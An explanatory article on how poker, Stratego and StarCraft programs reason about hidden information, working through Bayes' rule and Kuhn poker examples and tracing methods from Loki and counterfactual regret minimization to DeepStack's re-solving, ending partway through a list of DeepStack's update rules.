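# How game-playing AI infers what its opponent is hiding

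## What a player can infer from an opponent's moves

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Poker, Stratego and StarCraft are games of imperfect information, in which each player must act without seeing part of the game, called the hidden state. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards. A Stratego player sees where the opponent's pieces stand but not which pieces they are, and a StarCraft player sees only the ground near their own units and buildings.

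Since the 1990s, researchers have tried several ways to make programs handle hidden information. Some programs compute probabilities over the hidden state. Others receive a few simple deductions as input, keep a learned memory of the game so far, or include a second neural network used only to predict what the opponent holds. Researchers have also looked for such predictions inside networks not designed to make them, using probes, which are small models trained to predict some fact from another network's internal activations.

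Players act differently with different cards, so an opponent's action is evidence about their cards. The strength of that evidence depends on how the opponent plays, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty in the field.

### Bayes' rule for a hidden hand

An information set contains all the full game situations that look the same to one player. For example, a poker player who holds two kings and has just seen a raise is in an information set with one situation for each hand the opponent might have. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given what the player has observed. A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

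Before anyone acts, the belief follows from the deal alone: every hand that the unseen cards can form is equally likely. When the opponent takes an action $a$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$ before the action, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the opponent's policy assigns to action $a$ with hand $h$. The denominator adds up the same product over all possible hands, so the new probabilities sum to one. If the opponent would take the action equally often with every hand, the $\pi$ terms cancel and the probabilities don't change. If the opponent would never take the action with a particular hand, that hand's probability becomes zero. The player applies the rule again after each action, starting from the latest probabilities. Poker players call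 this distribution over a player's possible hands a range.

### One bet in Kuhn poker

The smallest useful example is a game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950. The pack has three cards, here a Jack, a Queen and a King in rising order. Each player puts in an ante of one chip and draws one card. The player who acts first, the opener, may bet one more chip or pass. If the opener bets, the other player, the responder, either calls by matching the chip, in which case the higher card wins, or folds and loses the ante. If the opener passes, the responder may bet, and the opener must then call or fold. If both pass, the higher card wins the antes. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so there are thirty possible plays.

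Suppose the responder holds the Queen and the opener bets. The opener has either the Jack or the King, and before the bet each was equally likely. In Kuhn's solution the opener never opens with a bet on the Queen, bets the Jack with some probability $a$ (at most 1/3) and bets the King with probability $3a$. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, takes this solution as its reference policy for the game and sets $a$ to 1/3, so that the opener always bets the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three. For any $a$ above zero, the responder's belief after the bet is

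$$P(\text{King} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 3a}{\tfrac12 \cdot 3a + \tfrac12 \cdot a} = \frac34$$

The chance of a King has gone from 1/2 to 3/4, and $a$ has dropped out: only the ratio between the two betting rates matters. (At $a = 0$ the opener never bets at all, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Bayes' rule supplies no belief after an action that the policy never takes, which is a real nuisance in larger games.)

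If the responder folds, they lose their ante of one chip. Calling wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King, so if $p$ is the probability of a King, a call is worth $2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p$. At $p = 3/4$ a call is worth −1, the same as folding, so the responder has no reason to prefer either.

Now change the opener and leave everything else alone. This opener bets the Jack and the King equally often. The two $\pi$ terms cancel, the chance of a King stays at 1/2, and a call is worth 0 against −1 for a fold. The responder should call every time. Two more openers complete the range of possibilities, one who bets only the King and one who bets only the Jack:

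| How the opener bets | Chance of a King after a bet | Value of calling | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| King three times as often as Jack | 3/4 | −1 | −1 |
| King and Jack equally often | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Jack only | 0 | +2 | −1 |

The responder holds the same card and sees the same bet in every row, but the correct belief about the opponent's card ranges from certainly a King to certainly a Jack. The correct action changes with that belief.

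### Beliefs from the rules and beliefs about the player

The responder in this example knows that the opener does not hold the Queen, because the responder holds the only one. The responder can conclude that the King is three times as likely as the Jack only by assuming something about how the opener plays. A policy-independent belief uses only the rules and the legality of the moves. A policy-dependent belief also uses how likely the opponent was to act as it did with each possible hand or piece.

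In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 types and tries to capture the other's Flag. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program. Its network receives deductions they call "policy independent", meaning that they don't depend on how the opponent chooses moves. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, which never move, and a piece that has moved more than one square at once must be a Scout, the only type that can. Other deductions come from counting pieces. At the start, any given enemy piece has a 6/40 chance of being a Bomb and a 1/40 chance of being the Marshal, the highest-ranked piece. Once it moves, it must be one of the 33 movable pieces, so the chance that it is a Bomb falls to zero and the chance that it is the Marshal rises to 1/33.

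But no competent player arranges the pieces at random. The rules allow the Flag on any of the 40 starting squares, but Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash almost always puts it on the back row, which has ten. An opponent who knew this could assign nearly all of the probability to those ten squares instead of spreading it evenly over all 40. This would be a bad mistake against someone who had placed the pieces at random.

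A policy-independent belief never excludes the truth, and a bluff cannot distort it, but it is often uninformative. In Kuhn poker, a bet leaves it unchanged because a player may legally bet with any card. A responder who held the Queen and relied on this belief would still give the Jack and the King a probability of 1/2 each, and would call every bet. An opener who noticed could stop bluffing and bet only with the King. If the responder otherwise plays Kuhn's solution, this change turns the opener's expected loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into an expected gain of 1/18.

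A policy-dependent belief avoids that trap if the player has the right policy to put into the formula, but learning that policy by observation takes time. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey et al., 2005) tested this in Kuhn poker under very favourable conditions. The learning program played first against opponents whose fixed policies consisted of two numbers, the rate of betting a Jack after a pass and the rate of calling with a Queen. The program needed about 200 hands to learn one opponent's policy well enough to win at close to the maximum rate, and longer for most of the others. It could profit sooner, and switching from exploring to exploiting at around hand 50 worked reasonably well, but a human opponent may only stay for 50 or 100 hands. Learning is also harder in real poker because players who fold do not show their cards, so many hands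 end without revealing which cards went with which action.

### Why the belief and the policy depend on each other

Those opponents had fixed policies. A thinking opponent considers what the other player will believe when choosing a policy, and in Kuhn poker one can trace the consequences of that choice back to where they started.

If the opener bets the Jack as often as the King, a responder with the Queen puts the probability of a bluff at 1/2 and calls every bet. Betting the Jack then always loses two chips, whereas passing with it loses only one, so the opener stops bluffing. A bet now means a King, so the responder should fold the Queen. But if the responder always folds the Queen, bluffing with the Jack wins one chip against the Queen and loses two against the King. The average is −1/2, which is better than the −1 from passing, so the opener starts bluffing again. If the opener once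 again bets the Jack as often as the King, calling with the Queen is right again and the cycle repeats.

At every step the belief was correct for the opponent's current policy, and acting on it gave the opponent a reason to change that policy. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in general terms in *DeepStack*, the paper on the first poker program to search ahead in a theoretically sound way. The right decision depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the player infers from the opponent's past actions. But what those actions reveal depends on what the opponent knows about the player's cards, and the player's own past actions have revealed some of that. The researchers argue that a program therefore cannot evaluate a poker position in isolation, as a chess program can evaluate a chess position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision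 Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, add that the value of a decision depends even on what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. For example, when the responder holds the Queen and the opener holds the King, the responder's belief still depends on how often the opener would have bet a Jack.

### Nash equilibrium and self-play

The loop has a fixed point called a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. It is named after John Nash, whose paper *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) made the "equilibrium point" the basic ingredient of his theory.

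At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the responder calls with the Queen exactly one time in three. If the responder calls with probability $c$, a bluff with the Jack loses two chips against a King and, against a Queen, loses two with probability $c$ and wins one otherwise. Its average value is $-\tfrac12 - \tfrac32 c$. Passing with the Jack is always worth −1, so the two are equal at $c = 1/3$, and the opener can't gain by changing how often it bluffs. The opener bets with three Kings for every Jack, which makes calling and folding equally good for a responder holding the Queen. Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy, and the responder's belief of 3/4 is correct given the opener's policy.

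Kuhn showed that the opener has a family of such solutions, one for each value of $a$ from 0 to 1/3, while the responder has only one. Under all of them the opener loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Bluffing here follows from arithmetic rather than psychology, and its frequency depends on the stakes. When the bet equals the ante, the responder, after a pass, always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a third of the time, so an opener who holds the Queen and sees a bet again infers a 3/4 chance of the King. When the bet is twice the ante, the responder in equilibrium bets only with the King, so the opener can be certain which card the responder holds after seeing a bet.

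In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy earns at least its equilibrium value over many hands, whoever the opponent is. A player who has one can therefore do without a model of the particular opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far its average earnings fall below the equilibrium value against the opponent best able to beat it. A responder who always calls with the Queen but otherwise plays Kuhn's solution has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand. If the responder always folds the Queen instead, the exploitability is 1/6.

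Equilibrium play is safe, but it gives up winnings against weak opponents. Against an opener who bets the Jack and the King equally often, an equilibrium responder with the Queen still calls only a third of the bets and loses 2/3 of a chip on average. A responder with the correct belief would call every bet and break even. Every designer of a poker program has had to choose how much of these winnings to pursue and how much risk to accept.

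Kuhn solved his game by hand, but nobody can do that for full-sized poker or Stratego. Programs approach an equilibrium mostly through self-play, training in which an agent plays against itself or its own earlier versions and shifts towards what worked. Counterfactual regret minimization, the algorithm behind many strong poker programs, is a form of self-play. In self-play the opponent's policy is the program's own, so every $\pi(a \mid h)$ in Bayes' rule is available. But two copies of a program that each chase the other's latest weakness can still cycle as the opener and the responder did above. Perolat and colleagues designed DeepNash's training method to settle at an approximate equilibrium instead of cycling around it, and Sokota and colleagues reduce the same kind of cycling by keeping the size of each learning step in proportion to a stabilizing penalty.

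A belief computed from self-play still depends on an assumed policy for the opponent. It is correct if the opponent plays like the program, but a human may play differently.

### How much there is to guess

In Texas hold'em, the variety of poker that researchers have studied most, each player receives two private cards from a deck of 52. There are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands, or 1,225 for the opponent once a player rules out their own two cards. A program can store a probability for each possible hand and use Bayes' rule to update all the probabilities after every bet.

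For Stratego one can count the set-ups from the list of pieces. A player has 8 Scouts, 6 Bombs, 5 Miners, 4 each of the Sergeants, Lieutenants and Captains, 3 Majors, 2 Colonels, and a single General, Marshal, Spy and Flag. The 40 pieces fill 40 squares, and swapping two pieces of the same type changes nothing, so the number of different set-ups is

$$\frac{40!}{8!\;6!\;5!\;(4!)^3\;3!\;2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}$$

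This count agrees with Sokota and colleagues, who give more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations. It disagrees with the DeepNash preprint, in which Perolat and colleagues write that a player must reason over $10^{66}$ possible deployments "for each player". The square of $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ is about $2 \times 10^{66}$, so their figure fits both players' set-ups together. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, DeepMind's announcement by Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), correctly gives $10^{66}$ as the number of starting configurations. The error matters a little because the preprint compares $10^{66}$ with the $10^3$ pairs of cards in poker, which is a count for one player. The equivalent count for Stratego is $10^{33}$.

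Even for the smaller number, no computer can hold a list of $10^{33}$ probabilities, let alone update it after each move. A program can instead keep a separate estimate for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 40 squares, or 480 numbers in total. But separate estimates lose the connections between squares. Suppose two pieces each have a probability of 1/2 of being the Marshal. If one turns out to be the Marshal, the other cannot be, because there is only one. The 480 numbers by themselves don't include this connection, so they are equally compatible with both pieces being the Marshal or with neither.

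StarCraft has no comparable count. In this real-time strategy game, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies all at once, without taking turns. A fog covers whatever is outside the sight of a player's own units and buildings. The fog hides the size and position of the opponent's army, most of the opponent's buildings, and the technology being developed there. The player also can't see the opponent's stock of resources.

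StarCraft differs from poker and Stratego in that its hidden state keeps changing. A poker player's cards and the type of a Stratego piece stay the same until the end of the game, so an opponent only has to update beliefs about them as new evidence arrives. A StarCraft player who saw an enemy factory two minutes ago also has to allow for whatever it has produced since, because a belief that was accurate then becomes outdated even if the player's reasoning was sound.

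In Kuhn poker the responder sees the bet, but in StarCraft the fog hides most of the opponent's actions, so the player has to reason from what a scouting unit finds. Bayes' rule then uses the probability of an observation under each hidden state instead of the probability of an action under each hand. Not finding something also counts as an observation. If an opponent of a certain style would normally have a second base by the fifth minute, and the scout finds bare ground, the opponent has probably put the resources into something else.

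## Early opponent models and precomputed poker strategies, 1998–2016

In the late 1990s, a group at the University of Alberta built Texas hold'em programs that tracked how likely an opponent was to hold each possible hand. The hard part was estimating the $\pi(a \mid h)$ term of Bayes' rule, the chance that this particular opponent would make this bet with that hand, from the opponent's earlier play. After 2007, the leading programs mostly stopped estimating this term and instead computed a policy for both players before the game began.

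### A weight for every hand

In hold'em, players first bet on their two private cards. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, called the flop, then a fourth, and then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. Players who have not folded by the end show their cards in the showdown.

*Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) described Loki, a program for tables of up to ten players. After the flop, five cards were visible to Loki and 47 were not, so an opponent might hold any of 1,081 pairs. The simplest way to evaluate Loki's hand was to compare it with all of them. With A♦ Q♣ and a flop of 3♥ 4♣ J♥, 628 of the pairs are worse, 9 are equal and 444 are better. If ties count as half, the hand has a 58.5% chance of being ahead.

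That count treats every pair of hole cards as equally likely. A jack and a four make two pair on this flop, but most players would have folded them before seeing it. Loki therefore kept a separate set of weights for each opponent, with one weight for each pair of hole cards, and used them in the comparison. It set the starting weights from how often that opponent had folded, called or raised before the flop. After each later bet, it used the opponent's betting record to estimate how strong a hand they needed to bet that way, then multiplied every weight by a factor between 0.01 and 1. The minimum of 0.01 kept Loki from ruling out any hand.

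Suppose the record suggests that an opponent bets with hands of strength 0.6, give or take 0.2, where strength is roughly the chance that a hand is ahead or will get ahead. Hands above 0.8 keep their full weight, hands below 0.4 lose 99% of it, and the factor rises in a straight line between the two. After a bet on the same flop, Billings and colleagues' example gives these results:

| Opponent's hand | Weight before the bet | Strength | Factor | Weight after the bet |
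|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♣ J♣ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| J♣ 4♥ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5♠ 5♥ | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Q♠ T♠ | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The jack and four are the strongest hand here and are fully consistent with the bet, but their weight stays tiny because the opponent would hardly ever have kept them. The queen and ten were a good hand before the flop, but the flop did not improve them.

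These weights do not add up to one. Pena's *As a reweighting factor*, which describes the successor program Loki-2, defines a weight as the probability of the opponent's observed actions given a pair of cards. Dividing each weight by their total turns them into a belief. Loki-2 also replaced the thresholds with an estimate, for every hand, of how often the opponent would fold, call or raise. The older method only distinguished folding from playing on, so a pair of aces with a weight of 0.90 would keep a high weight after a call. If the opponent would call with aces only 20% of the time and raise otherwise, Loki-2 cut the weight to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

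Re-weighting helped in simulated games. Billings and colleagues put one copy of Loki with individual opponent models at a table with nine copies that did no re-weighting. After 100,000 hands with bets of $2 and $4, the copy with models was ahead by about $5,000, while the others had lost more than $550 each on average. But those nine opponents all played the same way and never changed their strategy. Against people on an internet poker server, the versions with and without re-weighting both won consistently, and luck affected the results too much for the researchers to say which was better.

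### Poki and opponents who adapt

The Alberta group rewrote Loki as Poki, which kept the same kind of table. *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) gives an example in which a single bet changes which of two possible hands has the higher weight. A♠ K♣ starts with a weight of 0.40 and Q♦ 2♦ with 0.20. Poki's model predicts that the opponent would bet 30% of the time with the first hand and 90% with the second, so when the opponent bets, the weights become 0.12 and 0.18. If the opponent had checked (declined to bet), they would have become 0.28 and 0.02.

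In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Davidson, Billings and colleagues trained a small neural network on the records of individual players. It correctly predicted a player's next action about 81% of the time, against 57% for the model then used by the poker program Poki. The network ran offline, and the researchers did not know whether it could run in real time, so they identified the inputs it relied on most and added two of them to Poki: the opponent's previous action and the amount the opponent had previously had to call.

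Davidson and colleagues measured the results on the poker server in small bets per hand. A small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds. In the entry-level game, Poki roughly broke even without an opponent model, won 0.09 small bets per hand with the old individual models, and won 0.22 with the improved ones. In the advanced game, open only to players who had won enough at the lower level, Poki also won 0.09 with the old models and about 0.08 with the improved ones. Davidson and colleagues attributed the improved models' result to a losing streak of 6,000 hands and put the true figure at 0.12 or more. They may be right, but they found no cause for the streak in the log of those hands, and the measured result shows no gain against the better players.

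The gain there is likely to be smaller because the improved models made Poki revise its estimate of an opponent's hand more sharply after each action, which made it easier to deceive. A player with a very strong hand could call in the early rounds, which led Poki to give strong hands less weight, and then raise later. In many runs, Poki's win rate also fell noticeably after about 5,000 hands, apparently because regular players had worked out how it played.

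The programs also made little use of their best evidence, the cards that opponents revealed at the showdown. Papp (1998) notes that Loki ignored these cards. Loki also blended its statistics with preset defaults until it had 20 examples of a given situation. Davidson and colleagues list the neglect of showdowns among Poki's remaining faults. *The Challenge of Poker*, by Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002), rates Poki as reasonably strong but still far from world class.

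### Bayes' Bluff

Loki and Poki each worked with one estimate of how an opponent played, however few hands it rested on. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, kept a probability distribution over the opponent's possible policies instead, and updated it after every hand played. If the hand ended in a showdown, the program knew the opponent's cards $D$. It could then multiply the probability of each candidate policy $\beta$ by the chance that $\beta$ would have produced the opponent's actions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ with those cards. If somebody folded, the cards stayed hidden, and the program added up that chance over every hand the opponent could have held:

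$$P(\text{showdown} \mid \beta) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} \beta(b_i \mid D) \qquad\qquad P(\text{fold} \mid \beta) \propto \sum_{D'} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \beta(b_i \mid D')$$

The program chose a policy at the start of each hand and kept to it until the end, so it did not update a table of the opponent's possible cards after each bet. The policy already accounted for what those bets implied about the cards. To find the best response to the whole distribution, the calculation took each way a hand could end, multiplied the payoff against each possible holding by the chance that the opponent would have played that holding that way, and added up the results. Those probabilities served the same purpose as Loki's weights.

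Southey and colleagues first tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a game they had built with six cards, one private card per player and two rounds of betting. The program drew 1,000 candidate policies at random from its prior and played matches of 200 hands. It beat Vexbot, an earlier Alberta program that relied on observed frequencies, against opponents drawn from the same prior, though the researchers note that this is the best possible case for a Bayesian method. Against an equilibrium player, the program assigned nearly all of the probability to one candidate in fewer than 20 hands. This shows only that the candidate fitted better than the other 999. With so small a sample of policies, it may still have been a poor match for the opponent.

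A worse problem was that after a few unlucky showdowns, Vexbot's model could predict that the opponent always had the winning hand, and Vexbot would start folding. A fold ends the hand without revealing any cards, so Vexbot then never got the evidence that would have corrected the model. A prior makes this mistake less likely because a few hands cannot completely outweigh it.

In full Texas hold'em, a player almost never meets the same information set twice, so a program has to generalize across situations. Southey and colleagues used an expert-designed prior that described a player with ten numbers, such as how often they bluffed compared with the equilibrium rate. Over 200 hands the program did about as well as Vexbot, and the researchers suspected that 200 hands were too few. Even in Kuhn poker, Hoehn and colleagues had found it impractical to learn to exploit an opponent fully in a small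 number of hands. Southey and colleagues' method also assumed that the opponent's policy never changed, which they call unrealistic.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A program that plays an equilibrium avoids both problems because it doesn't model its opponent. In 1998 such a program seemed a long way off. Billings and colleagues quoted two leading game theorists who doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

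Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, and used it to solve simplified versions of hold'em with up to $10^{12}$ states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. CFR plays both sides of the game against itself over many rounds. In each round it goes through the whole game and computes the counterfactual value of every action $a$ at every information set $I$:

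$$v(I, a) = \sum_{h} w(h)\,u(h, a)$$

The sum runs over the opponent's possible hands. $u(h,a)$ is the average payoff from taking action $a$ against hand $h$ if both players then follow their current policies. The reach weight $w(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to this point with the opponent holding $h$. It leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions, as if the player had been certain to take them. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.

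An action's regret at an information set is its value minus the value of the player's current policy there. CFR adds up each action's regrets over the rounds, and in the next round it plays each action with a positive total in proportion to that total. When it stops, it averages the policies from all the rounds, giving more weight at each information set to the rounds in which the player's own choices were more likely to lead there. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at each information set keeps it low for the game as a whole. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

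In Kuhn poker, suppose the responder holds the Queen and faces a bet from an opener who bets the Jack with probability $a$ and the King with probability $3a$. The two deals are equally likely, so their probability can be left out, and the reach weights are $a$ for the Jack and $3a$ for the King. With these weights, calling is worth $2a - 2(3a) = -4a$, and folding is worth $-1 \times (a + 3a) = -4a$. Dividing the reach weights by their total, $4a$, normalises them into a belief of 1/4 for the Jack and 3/4 for the King, and dividing the action values by the same total gives −1 for each action. CFR skips the division because dividing every action's value by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best.

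They also closely resemble Loki's weights, which were the probabilities of the opponent's actions given each hand. Loki estimated these probabilities from a real person's betting, while CFR takes them from the policy that its other side is using in the current round.

CFR usually starts with every action equally likely. With either the Jack or the King, the opener bets half the time, so both reach weights are 1/2. For the responder with the Queen, calling is worth 0 and folding is worth −1, so the current policy of doing each half the time is worth −1/2. Calling gains 1/2 in regret and folding loses 1/2, so the responder always calls in the next round. Bluffing then becomes a losing play, and its regret falls. The policy can keep swinging from round to round, but the responder's average policy approaches the equilibrium rate of calling one time in three.

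### Abstraction and its cost

Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has just under $10^{14}$ decision points. In the no-limit game, where players may bet any amount up to all their chips, Moravčík and colleagues put the number above $10^{160}$. CFR could not visit all of them even once. Some methods therefore visit only a random sample of the game in each iteration, and *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* names Monte Carlo CFR as the most popular of these. But a table with $10^{160}$ entries would not fit on any computer, so researchers also had to shrink the game.

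Poker programs used abstraction to shrink the game. They merged hands of similar strength into groups, stored one policy for each group, and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the stored strategy covered only bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and an opponent bet 70% of the pot, the program had to treat the bet as one of those two sizes. This kind of abstraction reduced no-limit hold'em to about $10^{14}$ situations.

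This also makes the inference less precise. All the hands in a group share the same action probabilities, so a bet cannot make one of them more likely relative to another. And when the opponent makes a 70% bet, the program draws its conclusion about the hand from a different bet size, so it can miss what the actual size would have revealed. Solinas (2019) explains in *Improving Determinized Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Taking Card Games* that good groups are hard to find in bridge and the German card game Skat, because the result often depends on exactly who holds which card.

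In 2015 Claudico, an abstraction-based program, lost to a team of professionals at no-limit hold'em by 91 mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Moravčík and colleagues think such programs probably lagged behind experts because abstraction loses information, though a single match is not enough to separate that from other weaknesses.

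A more direct test, called local best response, gave a far worse result. It plays against a program whose policy it can fully access, and uses that policy to work out which hands the program is likely to hold. It then picks a good action by looking only a short way ahead. Because it doesn't search for the best possible counter-strategy, its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. Moravčík and colleagues report that it could beat four abstraction-based programs, including top entries from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by over 3,000 mbb/g each. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750 mbb/g, since the forced bets alternate between half a big blind and a whole one. The professionals who beat Claudico had no such access to its policy, which may be part of why their margin was so much smaller.

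The equilibrium guarantee therefore held only in the abstract game. To play the real game without merging hands, a program would have to compute its policy during play, as DeepStack later did.

A finished CFR table contains only action probabilities. For Kuhn poker, it would show that a responder with the Queen calls a bet one time in three. It would also list the opener's betting rates, and applying Bayes' rule to those would give the 3/4 chance that an opener who bets has the King. But the table doesn't include that number, and the program doesn't compute it during a game. The reach weights existed only while CFR was running, and they changed from round to round. When the program plays, it looks up the entry for its own cards and the betting so far, then picks an action with the probabilities listed there.

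## DeepStack and the opponent's hands it does not track, 2016–2017

In 2016, researchers at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities built DeepStack, a program that plays two-player no-limit hold'em without a precomputed table of actions. Each time it has to act, it computes a policy for the rest of the hand, uses it to pick one action, then discards it. Researchers call this computation re-solving, or subgame solving, and Moravčík and colleagues called its repeated use continual re-solving.

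A chess program can choose a move from the current position alone. In poker the earlier betting matters too, so DeepStack has to carry two lists of numbers from one decision to the next. One gives the probability of each hand that DeepStack itself might hold, and the other gives how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Neither list records how likely the opponent is to have any particular hand.

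### The trouble with a fixed belief

The obvious way to re-solve can produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit. It starts from a belief about the opponent's hand and solves the rest of the game as if the dealer had dealt the cards with those probabilities. In Kuhn poker, when the responder holds the Queen and an equilibrium opener bets, the opener has the King with probability 3/4, and calling and folding are equally good for the responder. A solver that takes that probability as given can therefore return any calling rate, but only a rate of one in three is safe against an opener who can change how often they bluff.

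*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gives a similar example from rock-paper-scissors, in which one player chooses first and hides the choice. If the second player assumes that all three choices are equally likely, every reply is worth zero on average, so a solver may settle on always playing rock. The first player can then win every time by playing paper.

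They also measured how much this weakens play in Leduc hold'em, which uses a six-card deck. They took a nearly exact equilibrium, deleted the strategy for everything after the first round of betting, and re-solved that part with a method that treated the players' earlier policies as fixed. With more computing time, the exploitability of the combined strategy levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand instead of returning to zero.

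### An opt-out for every hand

Burch and colleagues stored the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand, which is what the opponent could expect to win with that hand after playing to reach this point. They then added a move at the start of the re-solve that doesn't exist in the real game. The solver deals the simulated opponent a random hand, and the opponent either plays on or ends the game and collects that hand's stored value.

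Kuhn poker is small enough to do this by hand. Against a responder who plays Kuhn's solution, the best an opener can expect is −1 with the Jack, −1/3 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King. (These average −1/18, the opener's expected loss for the whole game.) The responder stores the three values, and the opener bets. A responder with the Jack should now fold and one with the King should call, whatever the opener has, so the solver only needs to find the probability $c$ of calling with the Queen. If the opener plays on, the bet is worth

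$$-\tfrac12 - \tfrac32 c \ \text{ with the Jack}, \qquad -\tfrac12 \ \text{ with the Queen}, \qquad 1 + \tfrac12 c \ \text{ with the King}$$

The table compares these with the stored values for three calling rates:

| Opener's card | Stored value | Bet, if the responder never calls with the Queen | Bet, if the responder calls one time in three | Bet, if the responder always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
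| Jack | −1 | −1/2 | −1 | −2 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 1 | 7/6 | 3/2 |

If the responder never calls, the opener plays on with the Jack and gains half a chip over the stored value. If the responder always calls, the opener plays on with the King and gains a third of a chip. Only a calling rate of $c = 1/3$ stops the opener from gaining with either card, so the solver returns this equilibrium rate without starting from any belief about the opener's card.

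However, the re-solve does produce a belief. The responder will mix calls and folds only if both are equally good, so if the opener plays on at all, it must do so three times as often with the King as with the Jack. It never plays on with the Queen, because that would give it −1/2 instead of −1/3. The opener's range after playing on is therefore three Kings to one Jack, which matches the 3/4 probability of a King that Bayes' rule gave from the opener's betting rates.

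DeepStack finds such solutions with a version of CFR. In the Kuhn example, suppose the responder begins by calling half the time. Playing on is then worth −5/4 with the Jack, which is below the Jack's stored value, and 5/4 with the King, which is above the King's. In the next round the simulated opener plays on only with the King, so calling with the Queen loses and the responder starts to fold more. Playing on with the Jack then becomes worthwhile again. The opener's range changes from round to round, and the responder's average calling rate approaches one in three. For most decisions in hold'em, DeepStack runs 1,000 such rounds, each with its own opponent range, and averages the policies from the later ones.

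### Protection against unexpected play

If the real opener bluffs more often than in Kuhn's solution, the responder still calls one time in three, and the opener gains nothing from the extra bluffs. Burch and colleagues proved more generally that if re-solving does not raise the value of any hand the opponent might hold, assuming the opponent plays its best, it does not raise the exploitability of the whole strategy. In their Leduc experiment, re-solving with the opt-out brought exploitability towards zero as the number of iterations grew.

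Burch and colleagues also started from a cruder strategy that ignored some differences between cards and was exploitable by 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving with the opt-out lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the method that assumed how the opponent had played earlier gave 0.39. But that method won about 0.004 chips per hand more in direct play against the crude strategy, because its assumption about the opponent was true there. They suggest using it only with reliable information about how the opponent has played.

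How well the opt-out protects the player depends on the stored values. If those values come from a responder who always folds the Queen to a bet, the stored value of the Jack is −1/2 instead of −1. Any calling rate from zero to one-third then satisfies the limits, and the solver may keep the old mistake. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) showed that a re-solve can have infinitely many such solutions, which look equally good inside the re-solve but differ greatly in the full game.

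They fix this by making the simulated opponent play on with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, in proportions taken from a prior belief. In the Kuhn example, giving the Jack and the King equal tiny weights is enough to raise the calling rate to one in three. The belief about the opponent's hand is used to choose among solutions that are already safe. In tests on Leduc hold'em and two other small games, this reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases, and the re-solved strategy was never more exploitable than the original.

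Storing a separate choice for every hidden state becomes impractical in larger games. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) therefore uses a small temporary neural network to make the opt-out choices. The paper reports that a program with additional training during play won more than 80% of Battleship games against an opponent without it.

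### Two vectors and three update rules

Burch and colleagues began with a strategy for the whole game and re-solved parts of it. DeepStack never has such a strategy, so each re-solve must supply the numbers for the next one. At the start of a hand, DeepStack gives equal probability to all the hands it could hold, and an initial calculation gives the value of each hand to the opponent. It then follows three rules:

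1. **After its own action**, DeepStack updates its own range with Bayes' rule, using the policy it has just computed. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the re-solve found for the chosen action.
2. **After the dealer turns up a card**, it removes from its own range every hand that contains the card. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the last re-solve found for that card.
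3. **After an opponent's action**, it changes neither vector.

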